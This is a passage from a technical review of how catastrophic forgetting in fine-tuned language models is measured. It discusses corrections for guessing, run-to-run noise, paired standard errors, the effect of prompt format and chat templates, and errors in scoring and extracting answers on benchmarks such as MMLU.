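| 90% | 2.5% | 0.3% | 2.2% |

The correction is exact for a model that answers at random, and the error is largest at a score of 62.5%, near the scores of many models in these studies.

Economics teachers had met the same problem with students. Smith and Wagner (2018), in *Adjusting for guessing and applying a statistical test*, sort the answers that students give before and after a course into the same four outcomes, and correct them by keeping track of who is still guessing. Their formula for the share forgotten can be written as

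k/(k − 1) × (F − Z/(k − 1)),

where Z is the share of questions answered wrongly both times. Someone who guesses twice on a four-option question is wrong both times with probability 9/16, and right then wrong with probability 3/16. Every three questions in Z therefore imply one that went from right to wrong by luck. The factor k/(k − 1) adds back the answers that a student forgot and then guessed correctly. For the unchanged model, F is 5% and Z is 15%, so the estimate is zero, as it should be.

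This version still assumes that guesses on the second test are independent of those on the first. Smith and Wagner justify this by assuming enough time passes between the tests for students to forget their answers. A language model doesn't remember the first test either, but a slight preference for option B on some question is built into its weights and may well survive fine-tuning. In the table below, a model either stays at 80% or falls to 70% purely by losing knowledge. On the questions it never knew, it either guesses afresh or repeats its earlier choice.

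| Case | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Truly forgotten | Harmon and colleagues | Smith and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 80%, fresh guesses | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0% | 3.7% | 0% |
| Stays at 80%, repeated guesses | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | below 0% |
| Falls to 70%, fresh guesses | 15.0% | 5.0% | 13.3% | 13.0% | 13.3% |
| Falls to 70%, repeated guesses | 10.0% | 0% | 13.3% | 8.0% | 4.4% |

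The last row has the same raw figures as the example of Harmon and colleagues, who give the share of forgotten answers as 6%. If guesses repeat, the share is 13.3%, more than twice as high. Neither correction is reliable unless we know how a model behaves on questions it can't answer.

Answer habits can even push corrected forgetting above its ceiling, which Harmon and colleagues say cannot happen. Suppose a model with no knowledge always answers A before fine-tuning and always answers B afterwards, and each letter is correct on a quarter of the questions. Both scores are 25%, so the ceiling is zero. The model goes from right to wrong on every question whose answer is A, so F is 25%. The formula subtracts 18.75%, leaving 6.25% corrected forgetting.

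Real models seem to fall between fresh and repeated guessing. Harmon and colleagues conjecture that Intellect-2, a model adapted by reinforcement learning, had hardly changed, since it gained almost nothing on the mathematics it was trained for. It lost 1.3% and gained 1.4%. At its level of knowledge (a ceiling of 79%), fresh guessing on four-option questions would leave about 3.1% in each direction, so it must have repeated a good part of its guesses. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), a study of how answers change when developers compress a model, also gives a reason to doubt that guessing is uniform. When a wrong answer to a four-option question changed, it became the right one more than a third of the time.

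### Answers that change from run to run

A model can also answer the same question differently on different runs, because evaluators often let it pick its words at random. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. The program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. Harmon and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6, which changes a 60% to 40% split between two options to about 66% and 34%. If the more likely option is correct, the answer will go from right to wrong between two runs about 22% of the time, with no training in between.

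If a model gets a question right with probability p, it goes from right to wrong between two runs with probability p(1 − p). The average of this over the test is the item-level forgetting an evaluator would find by comparing the starting model with itself. Running the starting model a second time measures this directly, without any assumption about guessing, and any forgetting beyond that amount is attributed to training. If q is the probability of a right answer after training, the expected excess is the average of p(p − q), which is zero for an unchanged model and gives the most weight to questions the starting model answered reliably.

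Harmon and colleagues ran every test at least three times and report the mean and standard deviation. The coding model's total forgetting is 7.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. This small standard deviation does not show that the figure is free of random changes. They occur at about the same rate in every comparison, so averaging several values of F gives a stable figure that still includes them.

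They also ran a check that deals with noise more directly. It keeps only the questions on which two runs of the starting model agree with each other, as do two runs of the adapted model, then calculates the share that went from right to wrong. For the unchanged 80% model with fresh guesses, this lowers false forgetting to 1.1%. Harmon and colleagues found that the check correlates strongly with their chance-corrected measure across tests. The correlation supports their comparisons between models, but it is weaker evidence that the measured level of forgetting is accurate, since a measure that is always a few points too high would correlate just as well.

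The coding model's gains put a rough upper limit on how much of its loss is noise, because run-to-run noise moves about as many answers from wrong to right as from right to wrong. In liberal arts it gained only 2.2%, so noise can explain at most about that much of the 7.0% it lost, leaving nearly five points of real loss. In logic, where it lost 9.5% and gained 9.7%, the figures could reflect a large reshuffling of abilities, a lot of noise, or some of both. A repeat run of Qwen2.5 would help to tell which.

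Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always takes its most probable token, removes most but not all of the randomness. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) measured how often two models that choose among given options changed a decision when the only difference was the serving software, a restart or the grouping of requests. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) takes the same approach with another model, and explains that the earlier study counts only changes beyond this noise floor as effects of quantization (storing the weights with fewer bits to save memory).

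Quantization mostly changes a model's decisions on questions where it was unsure. For one of the two models, questions where its top choice had a probability below 0.7 made up 16.3% of the test but 86% to 100% of the changed decisions, depending on the compression method. Where the model was at least 90% confident, one of the harsher methods changed 11 of 18,125 decisions. An evaluator studying fine-tuning could likewise record the starting model's confidence on each question, since losing a confident answer is far better evidence of forgetting than losing one the model barely preferred.

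Quantization also involves no new training data, which makes it a useful comparison. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) reports that rounding the weights of a Qwen model to four bits changed 6.37% of its decisions about which of two answers was better. The changes split 94 to 96 between the two directions, so accuracy moved by 0.07 points. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* explains that gains and losses tend to cancel because wrong answers, though fewer, are usually closer calls and change more often. A small disturbance of the weights can thus produce this pattern without teaching the model anything, though a developer who saw it after fine-tuning might conclude that the model had swapped old knowledge for new.

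*An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (2018) counted how often an image classifier got a picture wrong during training after having learned to classify it correctly. To see how much of this forgetting was due to chance, the researchers applied the same updates in shuffled form to a copy of the network, so that its weights moved by similar amounts but in meaningless directions. In the copy, no picture was forgotten more than twice. A similar control for a language model would be a random change to its weights as large as the one that fine-tuning made.

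Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, sample several answers to each question to estimate the model's probability of success, instead of using a single right-or-wrong mark. At each point in training, they split the net gain into the rise from each question's starting probability to its highest so far and the fall from that high to the current probability. In one run, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model learning mathematics had a rise of 15.6 points and a fall of 7.9, for a net gain of 7.7.

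Taking the best of several noisy estimates overstates forgetting. Suppose a model always has a 50% chance of solving a problem, and researchers sample four answers at each of ten points in training. The best of the ten estimates will average about 86%, so the model will seem to have dropped 36 points even though nothing changed. Researchers can avoid this bias by using half of the answers from each point to pick the best point and the other half to measure it.

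### How large a difference has to be

Even with no randomness in the answers, a score depends on which questions the test includes. The standard error estimates how much the score would vary if the test makers had drawn other questions of the same kind. For accuracy a on N questions, it is √(a(1 − a)/N). At 70% accuracy on the 14,042 questions of MMLU, this is √(0.7 × 0.3/14,042), or about 0.4 percentage points.

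If two models answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be about 0.55 points. Fine-tuning studies usually give both models the same questions, which allows a more precise paired comparison. Each question then contributes −1, 0 or +1 to the difference, and the standard error is

√((F + BT − (F − BT)²)/N).

In a paired comparison, questions that both models get right or both get wrong add no noise. Suppose that after fine-tuning, 5% of the questions (about 702) go from right to wrong and 4% (about 562) go from wrong to right. The net drop is 1 point, with a standard error of about 0.25 points, so it is about four standard errors from zero. The unpaired formula would put it less than two standard errors from zero, leaving doubt about whether it is real.

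*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this kind of comparison, together with sampling several answers to each question. The gain in precision is larger on small tests. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, where a score of 50% has a standard error of about 4 points. Pairing the models and averaging repeated answers reduces it to 1 or 2 points.

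These formulas treat every answer as independent, so they underestimate the standard error when answers are related, such as repeated answers to the same question. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for such calculations, the same model can differ from itself between two evaluations by more than the published gap between two different models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that a study by Messing found the standard errors from typical evaluations to be 40% to 60% too small. If that applied to the MMLU example, the true standard error would be between 0.4 and 0.6 points, and the one-point drop would be only about 1.6 to 2.4 standard errors from zero.

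The two models that Bakhtiari and colleagues fine-tuned on Panasonic's documents scored 1.26 and 0.05 points below their starting model on MMLU. Nobody can calculate the paired error without the individual answers, but it would be just under 0.4 points even if a fifth of them had switched between right and wrong. The 1.26-point fall is therefore probably real, and the 0.05-point fall is indistinguishable from no change. The second model could still have gone from right to wrong on 5% of the questions and from wrong to right on 4.95%. Neither comparison accounts for randomness in training. Repeating the fine-tuning would show how much that contributes, as Riemer and colleagues did when they averaged over seven runs.

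When the item-level forgetting rate is 5% on the full MMLU, its standard error is about 0.2 points, so 5% after fine-tuning is easy to distinguish from 4% in a repeat run of the starting model. MMLU subjects average about 250 questions each, which raises the standard error for a single subject to about 1.4 points, so a difference of that size between subjects could easily be chance.

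## How the prompt changes the measured loss

A model's score depends on the prompt as well as the weights. The prompt format includes the wording of the question, any solved examples before it, any instruction to reason first or reply with a single letter, and the markers that separate the user's message from a chat model's reply. Evaluators usually use the same prompt before and after fine-tuning so that only the weights differ. This can still be unfair to the fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning teaches a model to reply in a particular way to prompts of a particular form. A prompt that suited the starting model may now trigger the newly trained behaviour instead of an answer to the question.

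Models are sensitive to prompts even without further training. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) cites one study that found accuracy gaps of up to 76 points between formats that differed only in details such as separators, capital letters and spacing. In another, Llama 2 70B Chat scored 45.48 points higher with its best prompt than with its worst. These are extreme cases, but fine-tuning studies often report drops of less than ten points, and a prompt that puts the fine-tuned model at a slight disadvantage can produce a drop of that size.

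### Training on a single format

Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, fine-tuned mT5 XXL, a multilingual model with 13 billion weights, on a dataset that asks whether one sentence follows from another. The only possible answers were "True" and "False". They then gave the model trivia questions, each after one solved example. After 300 training steps, 90% of its replies were "True" or "False", and its trivia score fell from 17.58 to 0.15. Asked to summarise a report about Lewis Hamilton winning the Italian Grand Prix, it replied "True". Replying "True" or "False" to a trivia question is wrong whether or not the model knows the answer, so the score no longer measures knowledge.

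Wang and colleagues call this format specialisation and showed that it happens first in training. They shuffled the dataset's labels, which kept the form of the answers but removed their connection to the sentences. At the first step, the weight updates computed from the shuffled and real data pointed in almost the same direction (cosine similarity close to 1). After 400 steps, the similarity was about 0.2. The model had learned the form early and was by then learning the task itself.

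They then tried to fine-tune the model without storing the task's format in its weights. First they froze the model and trained only a soft prompt, a short series of adjustable vectors placed before the input. Then they froze the soft prompt and trained the model with it attached. They removed the soft prompt for unrelated tasks. The resulting model scored 92.78% on the sentence task, compared with 92.06% after ordinary fine-tuning. It scored 17.64 on trivia, about the same as before training. So the model could learn the task without losing the trivia. The experiment doesn't prove that the ordinarily fine-tuned model still held the facts, because the two models have different weights.

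*Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, 2024) proposes that a model infers from the prompt which task the user wants, and that fine-tuning skews this inference toward the tasks in the fine-tuning data. Suppose a model recognises 95% of quiz questions as quiz questions, answers 70% of those correctly, and gets every unrecognised question wrong. It scores 66.5%. If fine-tuning lowers recognition to 40% but leaves the knowledge untouched, the score drops to 28%. A new prompt that raises recognition to 90% would bring the score up to 63% with no change to the weights.

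Kotha and colleagues tested this by making prompts look less like the fine-tuning data, for example by translating them out of English, and recovered some of the abilities that seemed lost. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, cite the result as evidence that worse performance need not mean lost knowledge. If a new prompt restores the old answers without supplying them, the model still had the knowledge, but failing to find such a prompt doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone.

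Recent models behave in much the same way. Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained three models to estimate nutritional values from English descriptions of meals. Given "Hello, world!", a fine-tuned model replied with an amount of carbohydrate. The starting models recognised that a message had nothing to do with food 98.8% of the time, and the fine-tuned models only 22.6%. When the meal description was in another language, the share of replies in that language fell from 77.3% to 1.9%. They also tested eight mathematics models and eight coding models that other developers had fine-tuned. Across all 19 pairs of starting and fine-tuned models, scores on general abilities fell by an average of 33.2 points. Many of these tests check whether a reply follows instructions, so the average is a poor guide to how many facts the models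 lost.

The trained format can also include answer length. Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026), in *InstructReplay*, fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models with three to four billion weights on 9,600 questions and short answers about new facts in each of two technical fields. The training answers averaged about 30 tokens, whereas the models' answers to general instructions had averaged about 340. After training, the median reply to an instruction-following test fell from 190 words to 20. When asked for an all-lowercase letter urging a friend to vote, the starting model wrote 155 words in lowercase, while the fine-tuned one wrote a single sentence that began with a capital letter.

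*Augur* (2026), a system for rehearsing how people will react to product and policy changes, includes a very small test of how the prompt affects a comparison between models. Three models had to choose one of five actions in each of 11 cases. With the prompt that the system uses in practice, they scored between 54.5% and 72.7%, and a fine-tuned model with 32 billion weights did best, with eight correct cases. With a generic prompt, the models proposed actions that were not among the five, and the same fine-tuned model did worst, with no correct cases.

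Fine-tuning doesn't always cause format specialisation. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports fine-tuning 12 models to draw random numbers from a stated distribution, with a single prompt template. The researchers then added an irrelevant sentence about the weather, turned the request into a question, or restated it as structured data. The fine-tuned models' performance varied less across these prompts than that of the starting models, and was better on their worst prompt than the starting models' was on their best. But the models had trained on this task, so the result doesn't show that unrelated abilities survive a change of format equally well. *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2024) found format specialisation mainly when models fine-tuned to classify text had to generate it, and a weaker effect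 elsewhere. The risk is probably greatest when the test requires a kind of reply that was absent from the training data.

### Solved examples

A zero-shot prompt contains only the question, perhaps with instructions. A few-shot prompt puts several solved questions before it to show the model what an answer should look like. For a model trained on raw text, whether it appears to have forgotten much can depend on whether the prompt includes these examples.

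Harmon and colleagues compared the Qwen2.5 base models with Qwen2.5-Coder. With few-shot prompts, corrected forgetting across all test categories was 6.8%, 7.6%, 8.0% and 6.4% for models with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion weights. They then repeated the comparison with a chat template and no solved examples, as they had done for instruction-tuned models. Forgetting now looked large, but after reading the replies they traced most of it to the coding models' tendency to continue into code. They concluded that measured forgetting depends heavily on how an evaluator draws out the knowledge, especially after narrow training. Because they added the template and removed the examples at the same time, the comparison can't show which change mattered more.

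Few-shot prompts can also make a loss look larger. *Refine Large Language Model Fine-tuning via Instruction Vector* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024) used LoRA to train the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 Chat on three sequences of tasks. One sequence consisted of six tasks from TRACE, including judging the stance of Chinese social media posts, summarising meetings, writing code and answering science questions. The model was tested before and after each sequence on four general benchmarks, including the social science part of MMLU. The average scores were as follows.

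| Training sequence | Zero-shot, before | Zero-shot, after | Few-shot, before | Few-shot, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE, 6 tasks | 52.76 | 48.69 | 54.31 | 26.73 |
| LONG, 15 tasks | 52.76 | 50.28 | 54.31 | 49.75 |
| FUNC, simple instructions | 52.76 | 53.12 | 54.31 | 51.78 |

On TRACE, the measured loss is about 4 points with zero-shot prompts and almost 28 with few-shot prompts. On FUNC, scores rise slightly with zero-shot prompts but fall with few-shot prompts.

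The two studies probably disagree because the models trained on different material. Qwen2.5-Coder trained on raw text, which often requires a model to continue a pattern. Jiang and colleagues' model trained on single pairs of instruction and answer, which are very unlike a prompt with several solved questions. The mT5 model of Wang and colleagues didn't benefit from extra examples either, scoring 0.15 on trivia with one and 0.11 with four. An evaluator therefore can't treat solved examples as a neutral way to elicit a model's knowledge.

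Jiang and colleagues also separated knowledge from instruction following by asking each question in two forms. In the knowledge form, the model must complete a statement such as "The capital city of Japan is" with "Tokyo". In the instruction form, the prompt lists four numbered cities, and the model must answer with the number beside Tokyo. After the model was trained on the TRACE tasks, accuracy on the general benchmarks fell by 10.24 points in the instruction form and rose by 1.93 points in the knowledge form. They concluded that the model had mainly become worse at following instructions.

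This supports the view that a large part of such losses doesn't come from forgotten facts, but it isn't decisive. A model can also complete a sentence correctly because the right answer is the most fluent option, so an unchanged score in that form doesn't guarantee that every fact survived. The experiment covered one model. The size of the loss is also uncertain, because the 10.24-point fall is much larger than the 4 points in the table, although both figures seem to describe the same kind of training.

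### Chat template or plain text

A chat template is the arrangement of special markers that separates the user's turn from the model's. Instruction-tuned models often don't do best with it, even though developers use it throughout instruction training. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) found that applying the template lowered accuracy on all six models tested, usually by a substantial amount. In *The Price of Format* (2025), models did best on school mathematics problems and on instruction following when the test prompt matched the format of their fine-tuning data. On a programming test, where each problem already comes with a function header and a description, a lighter prompt that didn't match worked better. The format made little difference on two other tests.

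The chat template affects forgetting because it is part of the context in which a model learns new behavior. Shi and colleagues' attempts to prevent forgetting give indirect evidence. During fine-tuning, they penalized the model for departing from the starting model's predictions, and they varied the text on which they applied the penalty. Without a penalty, accuracy on the instruction-following test fell by 44.9 points on average. It fell by 43.3 points when they applied the penalty to the short factual answers from the training data, by 14.2 when they applied it to text that the starting model had generated without a chat template, and by only 2.6 when they applied it to the model's own replies to general instructions inside the template. The model learned about as many new facts in each case.

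The short factual answers contained about a tenth as much text as the other two sets, so part of the difference may come from quantity. But the two larger sets had the same number of tokens, and keeping the model's behavior on plain text stable still left much of the damage in chat replies. A developer who tested an adapted chat model only with plain text could therefore miss a loss that users would notice. Conversely, a chat model fine-tuned on questions and answers without a chat template may give its new answers only when the template is absent.

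### Reasoning or a direct answer

Fine-tuning on short answers damages a model's ability to work through a problem in writing much more than its ability to name the answer at once, so the measured loss depends on which one the evaluator asks for. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, the median solution to competition mathematics problems shrank from 242 words to 42, and accuracy fell by 28 points. On difficult reasoning tasks, replies shrank from 122 words to 54, and accuracy fell by 36 points. On MMLU, which they scored by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, without any written reply, accuracy fell by 0.4 points on average.

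These models would look badly damaged on a benchmark that asks for written reasoning, but almost unchanged on one that asks only for a choice. The benchmarks also differ in content, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the prompt. A cleaner test would ask both models the same MMLU questions with and without written reasoning. The program's method of finding the answer in a long reply is a separate source of error.

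Shorter replies went together with larger losses. Across 60 models that Shi and colleagues adapted in various ways, the rank correlation between reply length, relative to the starting model, and the change in accuracy was 0.77 to 0.84 on three benchmarks. On questions that the starting model had answered correctly, adapted models failed less than 20% of the time when their reply was within 25% of the original length, and far more often when it was much shorter or longer. But length isn't the only cause, because models that also trained on answers to general instructions from an outside dataset kept their usual length on the mathematics problems and still lost 4.3 points there on average. An instruction to "show your working" would therefore probably recover only some of the loss.

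### When a base model and its descendant need different prompts

Choosing a prompt is hardest when the starting model is a base model and the adapted model is its instruction-tuned descendant. The base model has seen few or no chat markers in training, while its descendant has been trained to respond to instructions and may do badly at continuing a half-finished sentence.

The prompt can determine whether instruction tuning seems to improve or reduce a model's ability. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA3-70B and Kimi-K2. On school mathematics problems, the instruction-tuned versions scored higher with few-shot prompts that showed step-by-step reasoning. Without examples, they scored 32.7% and 31.2% below their base versions. Part of that gap may come from decoding, since the researchers decoded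 the base models with a method that brings out reasoning without examples, and the instruction-tuned models with repeated random sampling.

Harmon and colleagues give instruction-tuned models a chat template and an instruction to reason step by step, while base models get solved examples. On MMLU, those examples contain only answers. This particularly affects the mathematics results, because seven of the nine tests in that category come from MMLU. On those tests, the base model had to answer at once, while the instruction-tuned model could write out its working. Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights seems to have gained a lot in mathematics from instruction tuning, with the share known rising from 47.3% to 67.3%. But the prompt probably accounts for some of the gain, and would make any loss of mathematical ability from the training harder to see. Harmon and colleagues attribute much of the improvement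 to instruction-tuned models making better use of what they already know.

### The same prompt, or the best prompt for each model

Suppose an evaluator tests two models with both a plain question and a prompt in the format of the new training data, and gets these scores.

| Model | Plain question | New training format |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 70 | 64 |
| Adapted model | 52 | 68 |

The adapted model loses 18 points with the plain question and gains 4 with the other prompt. The loss is 2 points if each model gets its better prompt, and 7 if the evaluator averages over both prompts. All four calculations are correct, so the evaluator has to choose among them based on how the number will be used.

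The main argument for using the same prompt is that if the prompt changes along with the weights, nobody can tell which one changed the score. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), a study of whether 41 models can keep track of what a character in a story mistakenly believes, deliberately used one prompt for base and instruction-tuned models for this reason. Its researchers acknowledged that this could bias the results against the instruction-tuned models, and ran a follow-up on 21 of them with prompts in the format of their training. *LLM DNA* (2025), which traces which models descend from which, similarly argues for dropping the chat template so that base and chat models get the same kind of input. Dropping it improved tracing accuracy by 1 to 3%. But tracing is easier when a descendant resembles its ancestor, whereas a study of forgetting needs to detect the differences.

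A practical argument for testing with one fixed prompt is that people type ordinary questions into a model and don't try ten formats until one works. This argument holds only if the fixed prompt resembles what users will send, and a few-shot exam prompt usually doesn't. For a product such as *Augur*, whose operator writes the prompt, the relevant test uses the operator's prompt.

Using the best prompt for each model makes sense when the goal is to measure how much knowledge a model retains. A model that answers correctly under one wording and incorrectly under another hasn't lost the fact. A fixed prompt also favours the starting model if the evaluator or the benchmark's designers developed the prompt on similar models. Giving the adapted model a format that suits its training removes that advantage.

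But the best prompt is hard to find, and searching for it can inflate a model's score. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 60% with each of ten prompts, and an evaluator picks the prompt that scores highest on a 250-question test. The standard error of each score is 3.1 points, so if the errors are unrelated, the highest score will overstate the model's accuracy by almost 5 points on average. The evaluator can avoid this by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and measuring accuracy on another. The evaluator should also try the same number of prompts on both models, since trying ten on one and two on the other will favour the first.

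Giving the starting model and the adapted model different prompts also distorts the question-by-question counts of the previous section, because some answers will go from right to wrong due to the prompt alone. Sadrieh tested four models and found that, on average, 54% of the variability in their results on individual examples came from the interaction between the wording and the example, so a wording that helps on one question can hurt on another. The evaluator can estimate how many answers change because of the prompt by giving the starting model both prompts and counting the changes, as with a repeat run.

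Solved examples would defeat the purpose of some tests by showing the model how to behave. A truthfulness test measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions when nobody has warned it against them, and a safety test measures how it responds to a harmful request by default. Harmon and colleagues therefore leave such tests out of every comparison that includes a base model. They suggest that future studies try examples that show the question-and-answer layout but contain no real content, which would teach the format without demonstrating the behaviour.

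*Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026) gives every model the same short general instructions, with no tuning for particular models, but varies the format by model type. Instruction-tuned models get a direct question, base models get a statement to complete, and the chat template is added for any model that has one. This prevents a search for prompts that favor a model, while still giving each type of model an input it can handle. It would not have helped with the mT5 model, which replied "True" to trivia questions, because the format depends on the type of model and not on what a particular fine-tuning run taught it. For a narrowly fine-tuned model, an evaluator would have to add at least one prompt in the format of its training data, run the starting model on that prompt too, and report all four scores.

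## How the answer is scored

Once an evaluator has chosen a prompt, a program has to turn the model's output into one of the four options. The three common methods for doing this can give the same model different scores on the same question, and fine-tuning can raise a model's score under one method while lowering it under another.

### One question, four results

One MMLU question asks how glucose gets into a muscle cell. The correct option is A, through transporter proteins called GLUT4. The prompt lists the options and ends with "Answer:". Suppose a model assigns these probabilities to what comes next.

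| Option | Probability of the letter | Tokens in the full text | Sum of log-probabilities | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. through GLUT4 transporter proteins | 0.20 | 8 | −12.0 | −1.50 |
| B. only in the presence of insulin | 0.12 | 7 | −7.7 | −1.10 |
| C. through hexokinase | 0.05 | 5 | −7.0 | −1.40 |
| D. through monocarboxylic acid transporters | 0.03 | 8 | −14.4 | −1.80 |

The simplest method compares the probabilities the model gives to A, B, C and D as the next token and picks the largest. Here that is A, so the model gets the point. All other tokens are ignored. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* shows a model whose most probable next word was "Zygote", which was not an option. The model still got the point because it gave the correct letter a higher probability than the other three.

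Another method compares the probabilities of the options' full texts. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and programs add the logarithms instead of multiplying. Each extra token makes the sum more negative, which favours short options, and C wins with −7.0. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens gives a length-normalised score, and B wins with −1.10. "Only in the presence of insulin" is an ordinary phrase with predictable wording, which raises its average whether or not it answers the question.

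The remaining method lets the model write a reply and then extracts a choice from it. Suppose the model writes "Glucose enters muscle cells through GLUT4." A program that searches for an option letter finds none and marks the reply wrong. A person or a second language model would match it to option A.

### One model with two MMLU scores

In 2023, users of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face ran the same models through three evaluation programs. The original MMLU program compared the probabilities the model gave to the answer letters. Stanford's HELM required the model to write the correct letter. EleutherAI's program, which the leaderboard used, compared the probabilities of the full answer texts. Four of the eight models scored as follows.

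| Model | Letters compared | Letter written | Option texts compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

LLaMA 65B scored about 15 points lower when the program compared option texts instead of letters, and Falcon 40B overtook it. The prompts also differed slightly, so scoring may not account for the whole drop. Comparing texts also narrowed the differences between models. LLaMA 65B leads LLaMA 7B by 28.5 points when the program compares letters and by 14.6 when it compares texts. If fine-tuning had made the larger model as weak as the smaller one, the measured loss would have been about twice as large with letters as with texts.

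EleutherAI's contributors then changed their program to match the original. Hugging Face did not declare any method best. It noted that comparing probabilities narrows the possible answers, which may help weak models too much, and that companies often don't reveal their models' probabilities. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) still required models to write the letter themselves. A commenter in Hugging Face's *MMLU blog post discussion* (2023) had objected that most chat models reply conversationally, so nobody should expect the first token to be a letter.

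The scoring method also limits what a very low score can mean. Unreadable replies can push a score below 25% if the model writes its answer, but not if the program compares letters or texts, because the program then always picks one of the four options.

### Errors in reading written replies

Evaluators now often let a model reason at length and then search its reply with regular expressions, which match patterns of characters. A rule that takes the first letter after "the answer is" would read "the answer is definitely B" as D. *ABCD* (2026) tries four patterns on MMLU-Pro replies, in order: the words "answer is", the label "Answer:", the text of an option, and finally the last sentence. It attributes most of the remaining failures to formatting, such as missing spaces. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) adds a second language model, which reads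 the question and the reply and names a letter. It uses the letter from the patterns only when the second model gives none.

Scoring programs can also misread numbers. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a widely available program for scoring mathematics in several languages that treats every full stop as a decimal point and drops the zeros after it. If a model answering in German correctly writes "1.000" for one thousand, the program converts it to 1 and marks it wrong.

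In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) measured how much such errors matter. They ran 36 instruction-tuned models on 15 tests and asked each model to end its reply with "Final answer:" and its choice. They then compared the marks from regular expressions with those from a language model that saw the question, the reply and the correct answer. The language model's marks matched human marks 97.5% of the time. On MMLU, the regular expressions understated some models' accuracy by more than 25 points.

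| Model | Replies with no readable answer | Points lost on those replies | Points lost on other replies | Total understatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 21.8% | 11.7 | 6.2 | 17.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.6% | 0.5 | 25.9 | 26.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.1% | 0.0 | 27.9 | 27.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The program found an answer in almost every reply from Qwen3 32B but marked correct answers wrong on more than a quarter of the questions. This would happen if, for example, a model wrote the letter followed by the text of the option and the program accepted only the letter. If fine-tuning changed a model's writing habits from those of Gemma 3 12B to those of Llama 3 8B, this program could record a 26-point loss even if the model had forgotten nothing.

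The size of the error depends on the program as well as the model. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) also tested Qwen3 32B on MMLU and found a much smaller gap, with a score of 79% from regular expressions and 85% from human readers. Even so, Gemma 3 27B beat Qwen3 32B under the regular expressions and lost to it under human marking. The most extreme case comes from *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests. On one test, the same replies from a model called Primus-Merged scored 0.3% when the whole reply had to match the correct answer and 80.0% when only the beginning had to match.

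### How fine-tuning makes answers harder to read

Fine-tuning changes how a model writes, so it can cause extraction errors that the starting model didn't have. Harmon and colleagues told models to write "Answer:" and a letter on the last line, with no extra punctuation, lowercase letters or asterisks. Some of the models had been trained further on a large amount of reasoning about code, and two recurring patterns in their output broke this format.

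Some models gave a number instead of a letter when the options were numbers. Asked how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100, such a model might write "Answer: 76" when 76 is option B. The reasoning and result are correct, but a program that accepts only letters marks the reply wrong. Other models put the answer inside Python code, such as a line that stores "B" in a variable, where a program that searches for "Answer: B" would not find it. Harmon and colleagues concluded that the forgetting they measured in these models depended heavily on the extraction method, and suspected that weaker instruction following was the main cause.

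Unreadable replies can also come from real damage to the model. The same researchers tried to reduce forgetting by averaging the weights of OpenThinker3, a reasoning model, with those of the model it was fine-tuned from. The merged model often repeated words or phrases and never reached a final answer. Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, a mathematics model, sometimes produced random text in several languages. A better pattern would not recover an answer from such replies, because they don't contain one.

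*Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) gives a rough idea of how often each problem occurs in models that mostly follow the format. A manual check of 500 replies found that the program had extracted an answer from 98.7% of them. Of the replies it failed on, 47% gave several contradictory answers, 31% buried the answer in thousands of tokens, and 22% were faulty output such as endless repetition of a character. Only the buried answers are clear cases of the program missing an answer the model gave.

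### Separating unread answers from wrong ones

The parse rate is the share of replies from which the program can extract a choice. If unread replies count as wrong, then

accuracy = parse rate × accuracy on readable replies.

Suppose a starting model scores 70% with 99% of its replies readable, and the adapted model scores 60% with 85% readable. Accuracy on readable replies is 70/99, or 70.7%, for the starting model and 60/85, or 70.6%, for the adapted model. Of the ten-point drop, 9.9 points come from fewer readable replies and 0.1 from lower accuracy on the readable ones. The adaptation appears not to have reduced the model's knowledge.

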